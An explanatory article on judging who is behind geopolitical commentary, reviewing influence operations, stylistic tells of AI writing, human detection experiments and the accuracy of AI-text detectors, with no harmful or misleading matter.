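# Judging who is behind geopolitical commentary: why writing style and web addresses mislead

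## What a reader needs to find out, and how wrong answers are counted

Geopolitical commentary is writing that explains or argues about wars, diplomacy and other dealings between states. Here it includes newspaper op-eds, reports from think tanks (institutes that publish policy research), analysis posts on blogs and newsletters, and articles laid out like news. People often see such a piece as a bare link, without knowing the author or publisher, and quickly judge where it came from. They suspect a machine, and perhaps a propagandist, if the prose sounds like a chatbot, and they assume the source is respectable if it has a sober web address or institute's name. Either judgment can be wrong. For example, the International Burke Institute gave a street address in Israel, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced accounts promoting it to operators very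 likely in Russia.

### Four questions about one article

The question "Where did this come from?" has three parts: which person or program wrote the piece, who had the ideas, and who commissioned, paid for or published it and so stands behind it. Together, the answers make up the piece's provenance. Provenance does not settle whether the piece's claims are true.

A text's ideas and wording can come from different sources. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI models recognise AI writing, defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say (its claims, events and organisation) and its prose as the words used to say it. A person or a model can supply either one, so there are four combinations, including a person retelling a model's ideas in her own words. The amount of AI involvement in the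 wording also varies. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sets out six levels: no generative AI, autocomplete, a simple prompt, a detailed prompt, a long conversation in which the author corrects and redirects the model, and a structured pipeline of many steps. "Mixed text" means any text to which both a person and an AI contributed, so the term covers many kinds of collaboration.

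The gap between the writer and the party behind the writing is much older than AI. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the animator, who produces an utterance, from the author, who composes it, and the principal, whose position it establishes. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) applies his scheme to AI in the workplace. A press secretary voices words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office, and the presidential seal on the podium shows everyone in the room this arrangement. AI brings a similar split into ordinary writing, where there is no such sign and readers assume that one person filled all three roles.

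Four invented pieces show how freely the answers combine.

A retired naval officer in Lisbon writes a careful analysis of a blockade in awkward English and has a chatbot smooth it out before she posts it under her own name. Most of the wording is the chatbot's, but the ideas are hers, she stands behind them, and the analysis is sound.

A consultancy hires a freelance journalist in Nairobi to write an op-ed against a port deal. He writes every word himself and believes what he says. He doesn't know that the consultancy's client is a government that wants the port for itself.

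A column by "an American commentator" reports that a missile hit a water treatment plant. The commentator does not exist, but the missile did hit the plant, and satellite photographs show the crater.

A forty-year-old institute with a real director and published accounts reports that an army has moved two divisions to a border. The claim is false because the institute's analyst misread the date on an image, but nobody meant to deceive anyone.

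Real operations resemble some of these. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives ran a body called the Social Research Center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did original research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for. A reader who checked the prose for signs of AI would have found mostly human work and learned nothing about the sponsor. In the same month, OpenAI exposed an Iranian influence operation (an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) that had placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) points out that the arguments in those articles need not have been false. The operators misled readers about who was speaking, which is different from misleading them about the war.

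Any combination of the four answers can occur, but they are probably not statistically independent, so an answer to one question can be evidence about another. For example, a hidden sponsor is a good reason to check a claim harder, since somebody went to the trouble of hiding. Finding out how strong such evidence is requires counting cases, because intuition is a poor guide.

Intelligence services have long tried to judge a source separately from its claims. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each item a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Analysts are supposed to choose the two independently. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 74 intelligence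 analysts and 175 other people on such ratings. It also reviews older research in which the two grades mostly matched, as in A1, B2 or C3. Analysts also seem to let the grade for the source guide the grade for the claim, and not the other way round. If professionals with a written rule tend to merge the two questions, ordinary readers probably do too.

### Shortcuts and how to measure them

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making a judgement without using all the information. People use heuristics when they lack the time to gather all of it or the expertise to use it. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) treat how well a given heuristic performs as a question for testing, and reject the older view in psychology that saving effort always reduces accuracy.

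Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a well-known and successful heuristic for sorting heart attack patients into high and low risk. A hospital could weigh 19 measurements, but this decision tree uses at most three yes-or-no questions. A patient with systolic blood pressure below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 counts as low risk, and an older patient is classified by whether they have sinus tachycardia, a particular kind of fast heartbeat. The doctor can begin treatment sooner. A heuristic for judging commentary also has to work against deliberate deception, which the medical one does not face, because the people who build a false institute choose its name and web address with the reader's habits in mind.

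The sign on which a heuristic relies is a cue, and its usefulness depends on its cue validity: how much more often the cue appears when the conclusion is true than when it is false. As a ratio,

cue validity = P(cue, if the conclusion is true) ÷ P(cue, if the conclusion is false)

where P stands for probability. Suppose the conclusion is "this is a genuine research institute" and the cue is a professional website with a staff page. If 90 of every 100 genuine institutes have one, and 30 of every 100 front institutes do (organisations that pose as independent research while hiding who runs or funds them), the cue validity is 3. Seeing the staff page should make the reader somewhat more confident. If 90 of every 100 fronts had one as well, the ratio would be 1 and the staff page would be worthless as evidence, however common it was among real institutes. Psychologists often give the name "cue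 validity" to a different quantity, the chance that the conclusion is true once the cue has appeared. That chance also depends on how common front institutes are to begin with, and it is easier to think clearly with the two things kept apart.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The same idea underlies the figures that researchers publish for detectors, which are programs (or general AI models with a suitable prompt) that estimate whether a text was AI-written. Suppose an AI wrote two of ten articles and people wrote the other eight. The base rate, which is the share of texts that are AI-written, is then 20%. A suspicious reader flags four articles as AI-written, including both of the AI ones and two by people. A reader who never suspects anything flags none.

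| | Suspicious reader | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (AI articles flagged) | 2 of 2, or 100% | 0 of 2, or 0% |
| False positive rate (human articles flagged) | 2 of 8, or 25% | 0 of 8, or 0% |
| Accuracy (all articles judged correctly) | 8 of 10, or 80% | 8 of 10, or 80% |

The two readers have the same accuracy, although one caught everything and the other did no work. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the detection rate, the false positive rate and the base rate. The suspicious reader's flag is itself a cue, with a validity of 100 ÷ 25, or 4. Yet half of her flags were on innocent writers, because people wrote most of the pile.

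Counting a detector's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, which is rarely possible for articles found online. One solution is to test detectors on text written before capable language models existed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran detectors on English pages from 30 crawls of the web between 2019 and 2021, so every flag had to be a false positive. This measures mistakes only on old prose. Desai and colleagues also tested newer prose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English documents that they could trust to be human. It also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles from after the models' release, all of which Pangram, a leading commercial detector, had labelled human. Those flags may be errors, or the articles may be AI-written ones that Pangram missed, and nobody can check how they were written.

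The number of wrong answers also depends on how "AI-written" is defined. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a benchmark whose lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing. Flagging the Lisbon officer's blockade analysis could therefore be correct under one definition and a false accusation under the other. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that scores are ambiguous too. A result of "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that an AI produced the text, the probability that the writer used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks AI-like. He also separates three tasks that a score tends to blur, none of which identifies a sponsor: saying whether a text resembles machine writing, tracing how it was made, and vouching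 that a given person wrote it in given circumstances.

### Why a good cue stops working

For a long time, fluent, well-informed English was decent evidence of a competent author, because producing it took skill or money. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. It works only while incompetent authors find it harder to produce than competent ones do.

The best measurements of such a signal failing come from the job market. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a large site for hiring freelance workers, gave some of its members a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Until then, a tailored letter had predicted which applicants employers would contact. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed more than five million applications and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch. The fall was larger among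 experienced employers. Employers could not tell which letters were written with the tool, so letters written without it also became less informative. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These results are simulated, and Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the actual market.

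The mechanism should carry over from cover letters to op-eds, though the two differ. In the staff-page example, the validity of the cue fell from 3 to 1 because fronts added staff pages, while the figure for genuine institutes stayed at 90 in 100. A reader who recalls the good institutes she has known will find that they still have staff pages. She will see no reason to drop the rule, because she rarely sees the fronts, which are what changed. The employers' remedy of relying on reputation has a drawback here too, because it penalises honest analysts who are not yet known.

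Some cues are also informative only when they are present. Brandt observes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that language mistakes used to give foreign campaigns away, but AI now lets operators work in several languages without them. Clean English therefore proves very little, but mistakes are still some evidence of a foreign operator. One Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised its readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", and a Russian ChatGPT user had made its profile picture.

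### What a crisis changes

In Admiralty terms, an unfamiliar article on the first morning of a war is an F6. F means the source has no record from which to judge its reliability, and 6 means there is nothing to compare the information with. On a quiet day, a reader can often check the claim against other reporting without establishing who is behind it. In the first hours of a war, there may be no other reporting, leaving the reader little to judge by except how the source looks, which an impostor controls.

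There may also be more planted pieces then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation's articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the US-Iran war began. Honest commentary on Iran presumably increased too, so the share of pieces that were planted could have risen or fallen.

Fast sharing makes the problem worse. The Admiralty Code's top grade for credibility requires confirmation by other sources, and six sites repeating one article within an hour looks a lot like confirmation. Tracing the six back to one takes time. Someone following the news out of interest loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but a consular officer who has to decide tonight whether to tell citizens to leave may not be able to wait.

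## Judging the prose by eye

A reader who has only the article can still check its prose for stylistic tells, which are features of wording, punctuation or structure that people take as signs of AI authorship. At best, a tell is evidence about who worded a piece. The Lisbon officer's analysis is sound but would probably be full of tells, and the Nairobi freelancer's op-ed for a hidden client might contain none.

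### Where the tells come from and what weakens them

The most famous sign of AI writing in English is the em dash, the long dash that sets off a phrase. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces it to Markdown, which formats plain text with symbols such as hashes, asterisks and hyphens. Language models learn from a great deal of Markdown, in which dashes of various kinds separate one unit from the next. When a user asks for ordinary paragraphs, the model drops its headings and bullet points but may keep the em dash, which is also normal punctuation. Later training, partly on human ratings of the model's answers, then strengthens the habit or removes it. The evidence for this effect of later training is better than the evidence for Markdown's role. One of Meta's Llama models produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words before the later training and none after it, while some other companies'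 finished models produce a great many. Freeburg also discusses a rival theory, that models picked up the dash from digitised nineteenth-century books.

Freeburg asked several models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without instructions about style. These are the em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Instructions on style | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
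| None | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Avoid Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Avoid Markdown and em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. A reader who judged by dashes would mistake the essayist at the top of that range for an AI and GPT-5.4 for a person. Dashes also go out of date quickly as a clue, since the models that use the most and the fewest in the table are both from OpenAI, and the newer one uses the fewest.

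Dashes are more informative about large collections of text than about single texts. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, looked for them in the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints (papers posted before peer review). The share of these sections with an em dash was about 4% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and still near 4% in 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. There was essentially no rise in the acknowledgments, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. If people's own punctuation habits stayed the same, about a fifth of the 2025 papers with dashes would have had them anyway, and there is no way to tell from the dash which ones.

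Stock words such as "delve", "underscore" and "nuanced" are almost as well known. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after, continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, against 4 for the earlier one, and "nuanced" 51 times, against less than once. To test whether human raters could be the cause, Juzek and Ward recruited people in Global South countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there, and had them choose between abstracts with more and fewer of these words. They chose the versions with more in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. That preference is tiny, but training pushes the model towards whatever wins such comparisons, so the model can end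 up using these words far more often.

The raters' taste may also point to a source of false alarms. Nine in ten participants were from Africa, and if readers there like these words, writers there may well use them without AI. The Nairobi freelancer could look suspicious for that reason alone. This is a guess, since the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere.

Stock words also go out of date as clues. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became rarer in scientific abstracts soon after people pointed it out as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept rising. Some authors had apparently begun to edit out the best-known words or choose outputs without them. The words that remain tend to be too ordinary to identify AI writing. A cluster of stock words is probably better evidence than one, because *How much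 are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that papers with one such term had become much more likely to contain others.

But people are also picking up the vocabulary themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" became more common after ChatGPT's release. Some of those speakers may have been reading out text that a chatbot had polished, but the same research found a similar shift in spontaneous speech on podcasts, where that is less likely.

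Some tells are sentence patterns, especially the list of three and the contrast "it's not just this, it's this". In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), experienced AI users cited both when explaining their verdicts on press articles. Sentence structure came up in 36% of the explanations, second only to vocabulary at 53%. Human ratings are probably the cause here too, since Freeburg argues that raters reward prose that looks clear and well organised. But speechwriters and columnists used the same devices long before language models did. The study recorded how often experienced AI users cited these patterns, not how often human op-ed writers use them, so their cue validity in commentary is unknown.

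An even tone probably has a similar origin, because companies train their assistants to be useful to everybody and avoid giving offence. Russell and colleagues found that people with little experience of AI attributed any neutral text to it, so they flagged many articles written by people. Neutrality should be an especially unreliable sign of AI in writing about wars, because news agencies demand it of their reporters and many analysts cultivate it. A user can also ask a model for an angry column. The readers with more experience of AI looked for narrower signs, such as quotations that all seem to come from the same speaker, or a vaguely optimistic ending.

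Flawless grammar is a sign of AI writing because models learn from so much edited text that they rarely make mistakes. But copy editors and spelling checkers also produce it, as does a chatbot that only corrects a foreign writer's English. Errors are also easy to add deliberately. The *Text editions* of Bot or Not?, a public quiz from Lancaster University, include AI-written hotel reviews whose prompt asked for "some typographical errors". Even so, language errors helped expose the Burke Institute.

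Finally, first-person detail is an unreliable sign of whether a person or a chatbot wrote a piece. Readers expect a chatbot's writing to lack such detail because it has no experiences to recall, such as waiting at a checkpoint. But many honest analysts never write "I", and an operator who invents an author can also invent that author's memories.

Readers who call a text "AI-generated" may mean only that it is shallow or formulaic. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, found that some reviewers used the term this way. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not exist or chatbot replies left in the text. A leftover reply is much better evidence than any feature of style, because a human writer has no reason to produce one.

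### Early experiments

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether personal profiles were written by real users or by language models that predated ChatGPT. The profiles were of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Paying them for correct answers did not improve their accuracy, nor did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

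Participants tended to agree with one another, which means they were relying on the same cues, and most of those cues were bad. They took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human writer, although both were just as common in AI profiles. They took long words and grammatical errors as signs of AI, when both were more common in human profiles. The two useful cues were repetition and nonsense, which appeared more often in AI profiles. A simple rule based only on other people's reports of these two cues would have scored 58.8%, so people could notice the useful evidence, but participants also relied on cues that were useless or misleading. Later models write far less nonsense, so even this modest score may no longer be achievable.

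Jakesch and colleagues then used the bad cues to mislead participants. They trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used it to select AI-written profiles. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. An influence operation that knew something about what readers trust could do the same with op-eds, without needing a better model.

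Similarly, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, had already reported that people were close to chance at spotting news articles of about 200 words that the model had written.

### Recent experiments with ordinary readers

Results since then are only a little better. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half by humans and half by language models. About 59% of the 7,943 usable judgments were correct, and participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". Structured and factual texts were easier to judge than more complex genres. Participants who picked monotony or poor cohesion from an optional menu of reasons tended to answer "AI", but giving such reasons hardly affected accuracy. The Lancaster quiz had a mean score of 64.8% from 7,066 responses by July 2026. Its participants chose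 to take it, and many found it through a newspaper article about AI and language, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

Neither of these tests was about news in particular, but *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used news fragments. Its 1,054 participants rated each fragment on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and the average ratings for human and machine text did not differ reliably. This is weak evidence despite the number of participants, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate ability to tell the two apart. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, with some small open ones. The published numbers conflict too, since each participant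 reportedly judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments. The results are consistent with readers having no skill at all, and also with the 59% in *TURING*.

A broader systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), collected 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on detecting AI-generated text, images and voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. In one, 576 Hungarian readers of stories were right 66% of the time. The other came from a small study of chat conversations, in which women who knew that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% without that warning.

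Ramos did not compute an overall average, because the studies differed too much. The count of two in 24 somewhat understates how well readers did, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters rather than the number of judgments. A study with very few raters therefore could not count as clearly above chance, however well they did. In one such study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Much of the material also had little to do with political commentary, including restaurant reviews and radiology reports.

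### Readers who can tell

Two studies outside those 30 reached very different results. Russell and colleagues used 300 English press articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. Five people who regularly used AI for writing and editing read all 300. Their majority verdict was wrong on one, an AI article that most of them took for human-written.

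The articles came in five batches of 60. The AI articles were by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and OpenAI's o1-Pro. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues had the five readers list the clues they used, and told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The readers' majority verdict was still right on all 60. The readers had no training for the task and never learned which answers were wrong.

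Four people who rarely used AI, or didn't use it for writing, also judged the first batch. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so their suspicion has a validity of about 1.1 and is nearly worthless as a cue. The five experienced readers flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones, which gives their suspicion a validity of well over 20.

The majority was much more reliable than its individual members. One of the five caught only 16.7% of the o1-Pro articles, and then none in the final batch, because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch with Claude. Voting works when people make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least three of them will be right on 99% of articles. These five focused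 on different things, such as stock words, lists of three, or whether quotations sounded natural. A crowd of inexperienced readers gains much less from voting because its members share the same bad cues, so fifty comments agreeing that a column "sounds like ChatGPT" may all rest on one wrong idea.

The experts' notes also show how quickly a stylistic clue can reverse its meaning. The experts took dashes as a sign of a human writer and their absence as a sign of AI, but dashes have since become the feature people usually cite as evidence of AI writing.

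Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested whether 19 native speakers across nine languages could tell AI-generated text from human writing, using almost 9,000 examples from 11 models. Average accuracy was 87.6%. On news, it ranged from 80% in Vietnamese to 100% in Russian and in some of the Arabic and Italian tests. It was about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles.

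These judges noticed that human texts had more concrete numbers, names, places and dates, and more regional and cultural nuance. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood. Concreteness is a better cue than first-person detail because an analyst who never writes "I" can still name a specific bridge or brigade. But a model can also produce concrete details, and it can produce wrong ones as easily as right ones. When Wang and colleagues described the differences to the models in a prompt, the new texts fully or partly closed the gap in more than half of cases.

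### Why the results differ so much

Experience is the best-supported explanation, because Russell and colleagues compared the two groups on the same articles. The comparison is small, with five people against four, and selection played a part. One of the first five people they tried did almost perfectly, so they looked for four more with a similar background. Wang and colleagues also selected their judges, using 19 students and researchers in language technology to find the upper limit of human ability. Neither study estimates how the public would do.

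The task in most of the multilingual tests was also easier than judging an op-ed on its own, because judges usually saw a human text and a machine text on the same subject and had to pick out the human one. In Arabic and Russian, accuracy was at least 20 points higher on paired news articles than on texts that judges saw singly, though the single texts were tweets and academic summaries rather than news articles.

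Length probably matters too, since repetition and stock phrases are easier to notice in a full article than in a profile or a 200-word item. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty with tweets to their shortness. Genre also matters, independently of length. They explain the Wikipedia result by noting that models were trained on so much of Wikipedia that they imitate it closely.

The choice of model has a less predictable effect on how easily people spot AI text. One judge of Italian news identified the human text 88% of the time when comparing it with text from a small model tuned for Italian, and 100% of the time when comparing it with text from the much more powerful GPT-4o. But with Arabic tweets, GPT-4o fooled people more. A reader's skill may also come partly from knowing one model's habits. The reader who made the false accusations in the Claude batch relied heavily on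 stock words and had never used Claude.

### Learning and confidence

Experience seems to help, so training might be able to replace it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. One passage in each pair was by a person and the other by GPT-4o. About half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for the others, and improved as they went along.

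Feedback worked mainly by removing wrong ideas. Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and that AI prose would be static and heavy with nouns. Those who got feedback relied on these assumptions less. A few of those who got none were wrong repeatedly, presumably because they never learned that their rule was bad.

Feedback had not helped the participants of Jakesch and colleagues, who saw one profile at a time, from older models. It may have helped more in the Czech study because participants compared passages in pairs, which makes differences visible, and every AI passage came from one model on one setting. Nobody in that study was tested on a new model afterwards, so participants may have learned to recognise GPT-4o rather than AI writing in general. Practice alone seems to help little, since the learning effect in *TURING* was 0.1 to 0.2%. Loth and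 colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. However, their participants made only about two judgments each on average, so few can have got that far.

Confidence was even more misleading. Czech participants rated their certainty from 1 to 7. In the group without feedback, more confident answers were less accurate, and those rated 7 were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate. Feedback changed when people felt sure, but the two groups were about equally confident on average. Similarly, the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study were close to guessing but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. The experts' confidence did fall when the articles got harder.

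People who read commentary online are nearly always in the group without feedback. They decide that a machine wrote a column, close the tab and never find out whether they were right. After years of this, they can become very certain without becoming more skilled, so their confidence is not evidence that they can tell. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study, by contrast, regularly asked AI for text and edited it, so they knew where it came from.

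### Applying the results to commentary on a war

Only some of this evidence comes from journalism. The GPT-3 test, the studies by Loth and colleagues and by Russell and colleagues, and several of the multilingual tests used news or press articles. The profiles, the hotel reviews, the mixed Czech passages, the ten genres of *TURING* and most of the studies Ramos reviewed apply to geopolitical commentary only by inference. There is some reason for optimism about experienced readers, because an op-ed is about as long as the articles they judged so well.

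Those articles came from 2024 models, and it is unknown whether the same five people would do as well against today's models. Participants in experiments also know that they are looking for AI, which someone reading about an air strike may not be thinking about, and in the chat study the warning made a difference of 33 points.

The press experiment also differed from real commentary in keeping human and AI text separate. A model wrote each AI article from little more than a headline. Real commentary often mixes human and AI text, so high accuracy on the unmixed articles is weak evidence of accuracy on mixed text.

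In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot's help, and warned some of them that detection software would scan the result. Most of what both groups submitted matched the chatbot's text word for word. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of these pieces and had them pick the one "written by a human", without telling them that both writers had used AI. The judges picked one from every pair, choosing the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although Tabach found no measurable difference in style between the groups. With only 41 pieces in the pool, one or two that happened to sound natural could explain that small edge. Because every pair contained two AI-assisted texts, the experiment does not measure how well people detect AI.

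## Running the text through a detector

Software is better than most readers at spotting AI writing. Kalashnikova and colleagues also ran two automated tools on the texts they had shown to participants, and the tools were 88% accurate, compared with 59% for the participants. The best detectors now score well above 88% on whole articles. But a good test score isn't enough reason to trust a detector's result for a particular op-ed, because error rates differ between kinds of text, and a flagged text is less likely to be AI-written where AI writing is rare.

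### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually from near the top. After "the minister declined to", the word "comment" is very likely and "yodel" is not. A word-probability detector passes a finished text through a language model and works out how likely each word was, given the words before it. A word with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, so a word that had a one-in-two chance scores 1, and a word with a chance of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. The detector then averages over all n words:

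average surprise = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(word 1) + log₂ p(word 2) + … + log₂ p(word n)]

Low average surprise suggests that a model chose the words, because people make odd choices more often. But an AI article about an obscure militia can score high because it contains many unusual names, and a human diplomat's communiqué can score low because it consists almost entirely of set phrases. To adjust for this, Binoculars, an open detector of this kind, divides the text's surprise by the surprise one language model would assign to another's word choices at the same points. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compared seven detectors, counted a text as machine-written when this ratio fell below 0.85.

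A trained classifier learns from texts known to be written by humans or by AI. A neural network scores each text, and whenever the score is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. The human and AI texts have to match in subject and length, or the network may learn to distinguish news from essays instead of human from AI writing. Pangram is a classifier of this type. Its maker's *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) argues that a usable classifier needs a training set comparable in size to those used to train language models, and that simply feeding a network millions of examples does not work.

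A detector uses cut-offs to turn its score into a verdict. Pangram set two for the downloadable version of its detector. Text below the lower one counts as human, text above the upper one counts as fully AI-generated, and text in between counts as AI-edited. A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI text. When Russell and colleagues ran Binoculars on their press articles, the setting tuned for overall accuracy caught 73% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, while the setting tuned to avoid false positives caught 10%.

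The newest approach is to ask a general model, such as Claude or Gemini, whether AI wrote the text. This used to work badly. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o, it caught only 57% of the o1-Pro articles and wrongly flagged one in ten human articles in their first batch. Desai and colleagues wrote a more careful prompt for their December 2026 study, which tells the model to judge both who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model lists the features it noticed, quotes them, weighs them against each other, and then estimates the AI share of the ideas and of the prose from 0 to 1. A share of half or more counts as AI. On about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on ideas rose from 85% with a bare question to 97% with the full prompt, but its accuracy on prose rose only from 88% to 90%.

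A language model can give reasons for its verdict, while a classifier gives only a score, but those reasons may not be what determined the verdict. For Claude Opus 5.5, the reasons sometimes included a date in the text, taken as proof that it was older than language models and so must be human. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

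Watermarking is different, because the company that runs the model has to mark the text as the model writes it. In one well-known scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, differently for each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words written by a person, there should be about 100, give or take 7. A count of 140 would come up by chance less than once in ten million texts, which makes it far better evidence than most features of style. But watermarking needs the model maker's cooperation, as Russell and colleagues note. A missing watermark is no evidence of a human writer, since the text may come from a model that never had one.

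### How accurate they are

Companies report nearly perfect results for their own detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected such claims, including 99.98% accuracy for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% for its competitor GPTZero. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that the next version wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI texts. Comparisons by outsiders are less favorable but rank the products in a similar order. In the comparison of seven detectors, Pangram came first with an overall score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, caught more AI text but also wrongly flagged more human writing.

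The largest recent test is the one by Desai and colleagues. They pooled 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, student essays, fiction, peer reviews and web pages, with an average length of about 750 words. People had written 11,689 of the documents entirely, and models 16,149. Another 8,539 had human ideas in AI prose, and only 50 had AI ideas in human prose. The false positive rates come from 9,687 of the human texts, all in English. These are the results for prose:

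| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | Human ideas in AI prose caught | English human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| ProseLens (open classifier) | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open model) | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

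The lowest false positive rates are based on very few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon made one and Pangram made none, so this test cannot be used to rank them. With one error in 9,687, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%. Pangram version 4.1 missed 3.3% of the fully AI texts here, roughly ten times the share that the company reported for version 4 on its own test.

Chatbots have quickly become better detectors. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents and counted how often each correctly identified the origin of both the prose and the ideas. GPT-4o from 2024 scored 27%, GPT-5.2 from 2025 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 91%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind. On prose, the leading closed models averaged 93 to 94% across the four kinds of document, compared with 83% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 71% for DeepSeek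 V4.1 Flash. The gap was widest on text with mixed origins. When documents combined AI prose with human ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI-written in 81% of them and Kimi in 62%.

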